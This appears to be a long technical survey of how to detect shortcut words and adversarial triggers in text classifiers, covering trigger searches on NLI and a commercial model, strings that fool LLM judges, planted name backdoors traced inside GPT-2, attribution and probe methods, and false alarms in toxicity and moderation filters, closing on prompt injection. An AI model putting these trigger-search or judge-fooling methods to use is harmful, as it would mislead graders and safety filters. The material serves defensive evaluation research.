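| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | "Nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | "Championship" | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | None | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | "Nobody" | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | "Joyously" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

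With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.4% of the entailment examples "contradiction". The five best triggers for contradiction examples lowered accuracy much less, by an average of 8 points on ESIM, 18 on DA and 19 on the ELMo version.

Some of the drops in accuracy overstate the classifier's fault, because an added word can change the correct label. For example, putting "sad", another strong trigger, in front of "people are walking" produces a claim that the premise may not support. This explanation is weak for errors on "nobody a man is walking", which isn't a grammatical sentence.

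The word counts in SNLI explain much of this. Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word by its pointwise mutual information with each label. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and all ten trigger words they list for that label were in the top 3%. Eight of the ten trigger words for neutral were in the top 2%, but only five of the ten for entailment were in the top 5%. The ranking can also be used to find triggers. Words taken directly from the top of the contradiction list, such as "no" and "tv", cut DA's accuracy on entailment examples to below 4%.

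A trigger can make a classifier mislabel a contradiction example as either entailment or neutral. Getting it to choose entailment is hard because few words in this dataset are strong signs of entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers recognise entailment largely by the overlap between the two sentences, and a fixed word can't increase the overlap with every premise. Consistent with this, DA labelled fewer than 3% of the contradiction examples "entailment" after they added any one of the five triggers.

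Words such as "championship" made DA label at least 94% of entailment examples "neutral", but the best triggers raised the share of contradiction examples with that label only from 10% to about a third. Overlap doesn't explain why this increase was so small. A likely reason is that many contradiction hypotheses already contain words like "sleeping" or "nobody", which push the classifier towards "contradiction" and offset the added word. If so, the small loss on contradiction examples doesn't show that the classifiers understood them better, because one shortcut may have counteracted another.

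### Searches on current models

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that can perform many classification tasks. Jev takes a text and a question about it, such as whether a news item is about sports, and returns a probability for each possible answer. Users can't access Jev's gradients, so the search relied only on these probabilities. It kept the 16 best phrases found so far, made 64 variants by editing a few words, and scored each variant by the average probability of the wrong answer on ten documents. It used about 110 words to do with instructions and layout, and excluded any that named the subject of the question.

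The researchers found one phrase for each of nine datasets and added it to documents not used in the search. The phrases flipped 114 of 264 correct, confident answers (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. In a second round of queries, the same phrases flipped 46%. No answers flipped when the researchers shuffled the phrase or used only its word for the negative answer, so testing those words one at a time would have missed the problem. Testing well-known tricks would also have missed it, because ordinary instructions to give the wrong answer changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests.

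A failed search is poor evidence that no trigger exists. On the news dataset, a search of 5,000 candidates produced a phrase that flipped only 10% of new documents. Yet a phrase found on a set of scientific papers, without using any news, flipped at least 90% of the news items. The search on the news data had therefore missed a much more effective phrase.

Liu and colleagues searched too narrow a vocabulary to find a topic word that acts as a shortcut, but an exhaustive search would be affordable. Running six to eight queries at once, they completed 2,000 queries in around two minutes for about $0.10. At that rate, adding each of 30,000 tokens to each of 200 inputs would take three to five days and cost about $300.

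Language models that judge whether an answer is correct also have this kind of weakness. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of wrong answers that consisted only of punctuation, and another judge accepted a blank space as the answer 66.8% of the time.

### Extracting phrases from real texts

Another way to find phrases is input reduction, which removes words from a text until only those that the prediction depends on remain. Haraguchi and colleagues used it to find the "is always" shortcut. They estimated how much each token contributed to the prediction, then masked the tokens one by one, starting with the least important, until the predicted label changed. The tokens left just before the change formed a pattern, which they paired with the original label. For example, a complaint might shrink to "don't like" with the label "negative".

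Reducing 1,000 texts of 30 tokens takes at most 30,000 runs, plus the computation needed to rank the tokens. The method can also find words that jointly influence the label, because it starts with texts in which they already do. However, if the label never changes, the method returns the last token left, even if that token has no influence on the classifier. Heavily masked texts are also unlike ordinary training data.

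To decide which patterns are shortcuts, Haraguchi and colleagues use three conditions:

- The classifier gives the pattern's label to more than half of the OOD texts that contain it.
- On in-distribution texts with the pattern, more than 70% of predictions of that label are right.
- The classifier's F1 score is at least five points lower on OOD texts with the pattern than on the OOD data as a whole.

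In their RoBERTa inference classifier, this search identified "never" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction, which researchers already knew, and "soon" as a sign of neutral, which they didn't. The classifier labelled 80% of OOD pairs with "never" as contradictions and 64% of those with "soon" as neutral. These figures would mean more alongside the classifier's overall rate for each label. If it labels half of all OOD pairs neutral, 64% isn't remarkable. The conditions also don't involve adding or removing the word, so "soon" is best treated as a good candidate for an insertion test.

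A developer can also divide texts into two groups, such as those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, and search for token patterns that are more common in one group. *What's the Difference?* (2025) compares programs that do this. One of them, Premise, uses compression. It keeps a pattern if naming it shortens the overall description of both groups, which avoids listing the same phrase in many overlapping versions. Another, SPuManTE, selects patterns by statistical tests. Some of the programs ran out of memory or took too long on large collections.

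### Telling a shortcut from an adversarial string

A trigger may be a shortcut that the classifier learned from its training data, or an adversarial string that happens to exploit the model's internal arithmetic. A learned shortcut such as "nobody" causes errors when ordinary writers use the word. An adversarial string is unlikely to appear unless someone inserts it deliberately, so it matters mainly where people have a reason to deceive the classifier.

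Four checks help tell them apart. The table applies each one to "nobody" and to the phrase that Liu and colleagues found on scientific papers.

| Check | "Nobody" on SNLI classifiers | The phrase on Jev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it work on new inputs? | Yes, entailment accuracy falls below 1% | Yes, it flips half of the new papers |
| Does it have a link to the training data? | Yes, the strongest of any word with contradiction | Unknown |
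| Is the wording natural? | Yes | No, it mixes words and symbols |
| Where does it transfer? | To another model trained on the same data | To other tasks on the same model |

New inputs don't separate the two cases. They show that the effect is real but not where it came from.

A link to the training data is better evidence, and a developer can check for one with the word counts described earlier. Sometimes the link explains only part of the effect. In question answering, Wallace and colleagues built phrases from the words most strongly associated with each type of question, but they worked less well than the phrases their search had found. For a phrase, it helps to test each word separately. For example, a classifier could have learned to associate the actor's surname "Fiennes" with bad reviews, while "zoning" and "tapping" seem less likely to be shortcuts.

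Natural wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search can be designed to produce it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search that adjusts the input to a text generator instead of choosing tokens directly, so that the triggers read more like ordinary English. Unnatural wording isn't conclusive either. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, found strings that made language models acting as judges accept wrong answers. Filtering out the odd-looking strings cut the success rate from 30.4% to 1.4% on one judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on another, which ordinary text could also mislead.

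Testing whether a word also misleads other models can help identify the cause, if the developer changes one thing at a time. If the word misleads a different model trained on the same data, but not the same model trained on other data for the same task, the training data are the likely cause. The results for "nobody" fit the first of these conditions, although DA and its ELMo version are closely related. If a phrase works on many unrelated tasks, as the Jev phrase does, the model those tasks share is probably the cause.

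The most direct check is to retrain the classifier on data in which the word is no longer correlated with the label and see whether the trigger still works. A company that has bought a classifier usually can't do this, so it can confirm that a trigger works but may not be able to tell where it came from.

### What the search misses

Ranking words by flip rate hides weak cues that occur often. Suppose one word occurs in 40% of texts and flips the label of 1% of those, while another occurs in 0.1% of texts and flips the label of 90% of those. The common word changes the label of 0.4% of all texts and the rare one only 0.09%, yet the rare word would rank far higher. Multiplying each flip rate by the word's frequency in the data the classifier will be used on corrects for this. Many of the weaker biases that the z-test finds involve common words with low flip rates.

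Searching single tokens also misses words that the tokenizer splits. For example, the search never tests a three-token surname as a whole, though it may be the sort of name that Eshuijs and colleagues planted. Adding a list of names and other long words to the searched vocabulary is an easy improvement.

A vocabulary search can also miss words that act only in context, as in the token-in-context pattern of Bastings and colleagues, and it can't find word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava found an overlap of more than two words in 88.5% of the entailment examples in their MNLI sample. Their method can find overlap, but they acknowledge that it can't find differences in topic or style.

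A deliberately planted phrase may be the hardest case. A gradual search works when part of a trigger has part of the effect, because each better word lowers the loss a little and guides the next step. But someone who tampers with the training data can teach a classifier to respond only when three particular words appear together. Any one or two of them would then leave the loss unchanged, so nothing would guide the search. Trying every three-token sequence on a single input instead would take more than 400 years at 2,000 runs a second.

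## Tracing a prediction back to words inside the model

A vocabulary search adds words to texts that don't contain them. Attribution instead starts from a prediction on a real text and gives each token a score for how much it contributed. A word that scores highly in many texts may be a shortcut, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. Attribution may also reveal a trigger of several words that a gradual search would never find, as long as some of the texts contain it.

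### Ways to score a word

Most attribution methods use gradients, as the trigger search does. In the table, f is the classifier's output for the predicted label, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ.

| Method | Score for token i | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | √(sum of the squares of the numbers in gᵢ) | How sensitive the output is to small changes in the embedding |
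| Gradient mean | Average of the numbers in gᵢ | The same, but positive and negative numbers can cancel out |
| Gradient times input | gᵢ · xᵢ | An estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding were all zeros |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ on the way from b to x) | The same kind of estimate, using gradients at many points between a blank baseline b and the real text |
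| LIME | Weight of token i in a simple linear model | How much the output changes, on average, when the token is hidden in random copies of the text |

LIME only needs to run the classifier, so it also works on a product whose internals are secret. The other methods need access to the model's internals.

Gradient length and gradient times input can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Suppose a token has the two-number embedding (0.4, 0.3) and the gradient (3, −4). Its gradient length is 5, but its gradient times input is 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. A second token, with embedding (0.5, 0.5) and gradient (1, 1), has a gradient length of about 1.4 and a gradient times input of 1, so each method ranks a different token first. Bastings and colleagues show this happening in a BERT sentiment classifier, where the token "eastwood" got the highest score in a sentence by gradient length and the lowest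 by gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on the name wouldn't know which score to trust.

### Testing the methods on planted shortcuts

To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues checked whether each one ranked the shortcut tokens they had planted first. They had inserted these tokens at random positions in copies of real examples, which made each dataset 20% larger. In their example of the ordered-pair pattern, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has label 0 because "zeroa" comes before "onea". For the two-token patterns, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

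The BERT classifiers and LSTMs (an older type of network) trained on these data followed the planted rules almost perfectly. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50% on the same test texts, which shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label.

Precision at k is the fraction of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If a method ranks "onea" first and "movie" second, its precision at 2 is 0.5. Mean rank measures how far down the list one must go to find all the shortcut's tokens, so a perfect result is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

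The table gives the range of precision across three datasets: short film-review texts, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. For integrated gradients and LIME, it shows one of the better configurations for each model.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
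| BERT | Gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
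| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME finds single-token shortcuts easily, but not pairs. In a later summary, Bastings and colleagues write that this is true of these methods generally, but it does not hold for all of them. On BERT, gradient times input ranked the planted token first in only 29% of the short texts. Gradient length found nearly all the ordered pairs on BERT, but only about half of the pair's tokens on the LSTM.

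Gradient mean probably does poorly on BERT because the average of the numbers in the planted token's gradient is positive in some texts and negative in others, which would sometimes rank the token first and sometimes last. The gradient itself is large, since its length identifies the token 99% of the time. On the toxicity data, the token's mean rank is 1 by gradient length and over 40 by gradient mean, which fits this explanation. However, gradient length can't show which label the token favours.

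A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. For integrated gradients on BERT, Bastings and colleagues tried three baselines: zeros, the embedding of the mask token (which stands for a hidden word), and the embedding of the padding token (which fills unused space). For single-token shortcuts, the padding baseline was the best of the three on short texts (0.79) and the worst on long reviews (0.28). Using ten times as many points between baseline and text hardly helped. More computation did help LIME, whose precision on BERT rose on the toxicity data from 0.67 with 100 altered copies of each text to 0.98 with 1,000.

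Each result comes from a single training run, and the planted tokens determine the label perfectly, which natural words rarely do. The recommendation to use gradient length is therefore well supported for BERT classifiers with strong shortcuts, but not for other models. A developer using a different architecture could train a copy of the classifier on data with a planted token and see which method finds it.

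### When nobody knows what to look for

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens an explanation should rank first. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. All their experiments used images, either X-rays of hands and knees or photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. To test whether a model relied on this signal, they used an insertion test, adding the signal to pictures from other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if this moved more than 85% of those pictures into the signal's class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

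For images, attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter to the prediction. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from the shortcut models scored 0.65 to 0.81, out of a maximum of 1, for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Someone who already suspected the tag could therefore confirm that the models relied on it. No method reliably revealed the blur.

Clean models also produced heatmaps that highlighted the tag. The similarity of these heatmaps to the ideal map was 0.46 to 0.61 on hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on dog pictures. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the clean models' maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the shortcut models' maps (0.71). A developer who trusted these maps could reject a sound model.

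Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of shortcut and clean models on images without the signal, to imitate a developer who has never seen it. They conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't reveal the problem, but their numbers are hard to interpret. For three of the four methods on hand X-rays, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. Whether this would alert anyone depends on how much the maps of two clean models differ, and on how a person would interpret the difference.

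Their user study addresses this more directly. They asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median for a shortcut model was 4 among people who saw no explanation, and 3 among people who saw any of three kinds of explanation but had no warning about possible shortcuts. It reached 2 only among people who were warned and also used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept someone defined in advance. The explanations evidently made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model.

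Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations of the other 60. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it did about as well on pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the signal's class, where a person would see nothing unusual in the heatmap.

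This shows that people can miss information about a shortcut even when explanations contain it. It doesn't give a developer a way to use that information, because the judge had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, and anyone who could train those models would already know what to look for.

These image results may understate how well such methods detect single-word shortcuts. A word is visible and has a name, so it is more like the hospital tag than the blur, whereas a writing style is closer to the blur. But the risk of false alarms probably carries over to text. Bastings and colleagues' precision figures come from classifiers that used the planted tokens, so they don't measure how often a method gives a high score to a word the classifier ignores.

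*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a further, mathematical reason for caution. It proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others', the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

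A model with a single input number shows part of the problem. If the output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.9 at the actual input, a complete method must give a score of 0.7 whether the output is rising or falling near the actual input, so the score can't predict the effect of a small change. The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they usually do. With the right baseline, integrated gradients ranked the planted token first in 99% of long reviews on BERT. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model many times, as an insertion test does.

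### Removing one piece at a time

Running the model many times, with a different part of the input removed each time, can also produce attribution scores. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) did this for image models that cut a picture into 196 square patches and treat each patch as a token. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. For text, this would mean running a deletion test on every word.

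A vision transformer accepts any number of patches, so the researchers could remove a patch completely instead of covering it. Covering part of an image can itself cause errors. In one of their examples, a conventional image network classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball, while vision transformers that received only the remaining patches still classified it as a panda.

Kang and colleagues turned the scores into a warning by using boxes that people had drawn around the main object in each picture. They divided the largest fall in probability from removing a patch outside the box by the largest fall from removing one inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies on the surroundings. For example, falls of 0.30 outside and 0.10 inside would give a ratio of 3. On pictures that all three of their models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained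 on labelled pictures, 0.68 for one pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and 0.35 for one pretrained with DINO. The three models have the same architecture, so training alone can change what a model relies on.

High ratios led Kang and colleagues to pictures with watermarks and to breast X-rays where the model relied on chest fat outside the breast. But ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars also scored very high, partly because they are so small that the box contains little information for the model to use. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't checked their ratios against known shortcuts.

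To use the ratio on text, someone would have to mark which words should matter. Removing one piece at a time also misses duplicates. If a watermark covers two patches and either is enough for the prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, just as deleting "Spielberg" doesn't change it in a review full of praise.

### Following an actor's name through GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues looked inside the model to find out how a planted name changes the label. The effect varied widely among their four classifiers, each with its own pair of actors, but this variation isn't visible in the average results. When the names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, adding the "positive" actor to negative reviews lowered accuracy by about 15 points for two classifiers and by less than one point for the other two. The names were equally common in all four training sets, so counting them couldn't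 have distinguished these classifiers.

GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers for each token's position and adds to it in each of 12 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The classifier's label depends on the numbers at the last position. To find the parts that matter, the researchers used a method called path patching:

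1. Run the classifier on a positive review that contains the "negative" actor's name.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same length in tokens, and store the output of every head and block.
3. Run the original review again, but replace the output of one head or block with the stored version, and measure how much the balance between the two labels shifts.

Across 200 reviews, one attention head in the last layer had the largest direct effect on the label, followed by two in the layer before. The feed-forward blocks had almost no direct effect, but the first-layer block strongly influenced what these heads passed on. The researchers interpret this to mean that early blocks add information about the actor at the name's position, and the late heads carry it to the last position, where it shifts the label.

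These heads are late in the network, but they carry information from early in the text. In GPT-2, a position receives information only from the words before it. If a review begins "I was excited about the new Morgan Freeman film, but I dozed off", whatever the model computes at "Freeman" can't take "dozed off" into account. The heads then pass the result to the last position as evidence for a label, which is why the researchers describe the decision as premature.

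They tested the explanation by transferring only these parts of the computation into reviews with a neutral name. The transferred parts lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the actor's name itself, and raised accuracy on negative reviews by 11.4 points, compared with 16.6. Roughly a third or more of the effect must therefore come from other parts of the computation.

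### Scores from attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads whose output shifts the label noticeably. A token's score is then

sum over the selected heads of (attention to the token × label shift the token would cause)

A token's score for an attention head is its attention multiplied by its label shift. The attention is the weight the head gives the token when computing the last position. The label shift is how far the head would move the balance between the labels if it gave that token all its attention. For example, if a head gives an actor's name 60% of its attention and the name's label shift is 5, the score is 3. A word with 5% of the attention and a label shift of 2 scores 0.1.

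A test of the head-based method as a detector used 1,000 positive reviews and compared the score of the shortcut name with that of a random name in the same place. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut name scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread, and a larger value makes it easier to set a threshold that separates the names. The head-based method and LIME had about equal AUROC, both higher than integrated gradients, and the head-based method had the highest Cohen's d. It also needs only one run per text, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

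The head-based method also found cues that nobody had planted. In a review ending "Rating: 4/10", it ranked "10" highest, while LIME ranked "vampire" highest and integrated gradients ranked "annoy" highest. In two other negative reviews, the head-based method's top tokens were "director" and the end of "Tarantino". Either could be a natural shortcut, and an insertion test could check this.

The researchers then switched off the selected heads and tested the classifier again:

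| Reviews | Name in the review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | "Negative" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | "Positive" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

Accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed, so these heads were of little use for this task. The average drop in accuracy caused by the misleading names shrank from 30 points to 6. However, the "positive" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points, so removing the most important heads did not eliminate the shortcut.

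The method has been tested only on actors' names and GPT-2. When the planted names were very rare in training, more parts of the model were involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to the shortcut name than to a random one. The method can also mislead when the model isn't relying on a shortcut. GPT-2 may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its full stop, which would then get a high score despite having no meaning of its own.

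### Measures from activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, for instance to recognise whether the text contains a shortcut. If the probe succeeds, the information is present inside the model, but the model may not use it to predict the label. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) therefore trained one probe to recognise the label and another to recognise the shortcut. Each probe defines a direction in the space of internal states, along which its output changes fastest. Singh measures alignment as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line. The idea is that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the label's.

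Singh planted shortcuts in 99% of the training examples for two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one version, negative texts were in capitals and positive texts in lower case. In another, positive texts began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The accuracy gap is accuracy on texts with the shortcut minus accuracy on texts without it.

| Shortcut | Model | Cosine | Angle | Gap |
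| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | Llama | 0.284 | 73.5° | 30.2 points |
| Capitals | Gemma | 0.225 | 77.0° | 37.4 points |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 0.007 | 89.6° | 14.0 points |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 0.009 | 89.5° | 11.5 points |

The speaker prefix is a harmful shortcut, although Singh treats it as a fairly harmless case that the measure correctly identifies. Its gap of 11 to 14 points is about as large as the gap for word overlap in MNLI (15.0 and 13.0 points), which Singh counts as harmful. The prefix is also the closest of the three to a single-token shortcut, since only the number differs between the labels. A developer who relied on the angle would have missed it. A more direct test would add "Speaker 1:" to negative texts and count how many labels change.

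Singh also added a training penalty to keep the two directions apart. For capitals and word overlap, the penalty raised accuracy on the shortcut-free or balanced test sets by exactly 10.0 points on both models. Four identical gains across two tasks would be an unlikely coincidence, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Activation probes can learn shortcuts themselves. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), an activation probe had to report the colour of a particular node in a diagram. It scored 100% on some patches by reading the patch's colour without detecting whether the node was there. Adding training diagrams without that node, for which the correct answer was "not applicable", fixed this. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes activation probes for harmful intent that reacted to keywords in conversations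 about a game in which players spread a virus.

Activation probes can pick up more than the words in a request, though misleading wording still makes them less accurate. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. When the wording was deliberately misleading, their accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, while the accuracy of a classifier based on word counts fell from 83% to 39%.

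An activation probe may also offer little over a simpler measure. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which physics problems would expose a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts. The activation probe had an AUROC of about 0.76 and a measure of the model's uncertainty had 0.73, a difference that could easily be chance with 135 groups of problems. A check that asks the model two questions, far fewer than an insertion test would use, had an AUROC of 0.67.

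### Combining attribution with edits

Attribution is most useful for choosing what to test. Scoring every word in 10,000 reviews by gradient length takes 10,000 classifier runs and 10,000 gradient calculations, while the vocabulary search takes 6 million runs. Attribution also covers long names and phrases that a search of single tokens would skip. A developer could average each word's score over all the texts that contain it, then run insertion tests with matched controls on the highest-ranked words.

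Looking inside the model can also explain results that remain unclear after editing the text. For example, head-based scores could show that a name pushes the classifier toward "positive" even in a review where deleting the name doesn't change the output. A developer who knows which heads are responsible can also try to repair them.

A developer still can't tell from a high score how often the word changes a label, or whether it can outweigh the rest of a text. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits measure the change in the classifier's probability, which a developer can compare across words and models. The attribution studies also rely on such behavioural tests. Bastings and colleagues confirmed the planted rule by checking accuracy on altered texts, Adebayo and colleagues separated shortcut models from clean ones by inserting the signal, and Eshuijs and colleagues measured harm by swapping names.

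Low scores are even weaker evidence. They may come from a poor baseline or an unsuitable method, as when gradient times input missed most of the planted tokens in BERT. Attribution also scores only the words in the texts examined, so a shortcut word absent from those texts gets no score, however strongly it would affect the classifier's predictions.

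## What the tests found in safety filters and toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers and the filters that screen text before it reaches a language model can flag harmless text because it contains a word common in harmful text.

### Words that name a group

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), from the Google company Jigsaw, describes a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). That is about 41 standard errors above 9.6% (z ≈ 41), so a simple word count would have found this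 shortcut.

To repair the classifier, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages to the training data, taken from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages. They tested the original and both retrained classifiers on template sentences such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and added up how far each group word's false alarm rate was from the overall rate. The targeted passages lowered this total by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%.

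On ordinary comments, the AUROC was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it, so a developer looking only at that score would have had no reason to prefer the repaired version. Calculating AUROC separately for each group word can also fail to reveal the problem. If a word raises the score of every comment containing it by the same amount, the toxic ones still score higher than the harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example in which AUROC is 0.93 for each of three groups but 0.79 overall, because harmless comments about one group score higher than toxic comments about the others.

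Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a broader test of 3,728 short texts, most of them from templates. They used it on two commercial products, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and on two BERT classifiers they had trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the share of texts each system labelled correctly.

| Example | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
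| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| "I live with two [group]." | Not hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| "I love [group]." | Not hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100% |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

The two BERT classifiers had almost equal macro F1 scores (70.8 and 70.3 out of 100) on held-out tweets from their own collections, but one did far worse on neutral sentences that name a group. SiftNinja's perfect scores mean little because it labelled nearly everything "not hateful", including 91% of the hateful texts.

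Perspective was right much more often on the neutral sentences than on the positive ones. Both sets use the same group names, so the names alone can't account for the difference. Perspective may have reacted to strong emotion next to a group's name. Comparing "I love immigrants" with "I love plumbers" would show how much the name contributes, but HateCheck has no harmless sentences like the second.

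### Moderation services since 2024

These false alarms were already well known when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. One test replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than its replacement. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on all five services, while words for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than "white".

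Swapping one group name for another controls well for sentence content, but if both names raise the score, the comparison measures only the difference between their effects. "Caucasian" was among the five words that contributed most to Amazon's false alarms on one dataset, so the swap may understate how strongly the services react to group names.

The researchers also sampled 928 false alarms, used SHAP to estimate which words had contributed, and recorded a reason for each. The last column shows how often the reason was a group's name in a neutral sentence with nothing else suspicious. ToxiGen is a largely machine-written dataset, and HateXplain consists of short posts by people.

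| Service | False alarm rate, ToxiGen | False alarm rate, HateXplain | Share of recorded reasons: group name alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 44.2% | 20% |
| Google | 39.1% | 76.8% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 61.2% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 42.3% | 6% |

Group names alone therefore explain a substantial minority of the false alarms. Other common reasons included factual descriptions, replies condemning hate speech, and slurs that members of a group use about themselves. These judgements are fairly rough, since the two coders agreed only moderately after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement).

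A classifier may often flag harmless texts about a group for reasons other than the group's name. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people toxic. Only 200 were, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The service also did poorly on texts about Muslims, but swapping out the words for Muslims changed its scores much less than Hartmann and colleagues had expected. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may be responsible, which a developer who tested only the group's name would have missed.

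Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Many websites will soon need a replacement, and test results for Perspective API don't transfer to other services.

General-purpose language models, which some websites may use as filters, can also raise false alarms. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a writer who says coming out to their parents was the hardest thing they ever did, but also the most freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged this sentence, while Gemma 2 9B did not. This is a single example, and it doesn't establish which words caused the error. Replacing "coming out to" with "moving away from" would be an easy way to check whether that phrase did. Superficial text can also affect how language models grade other models' answers.

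### How "ignore" becomes a sign of an attack

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text given to a language model, such as a web page it is summarising. The model may follow these instructions instead of the user's. To prevent this, companies use prompt guards, usually small classifiers that label a text as an attack or harmless before the model reads it.

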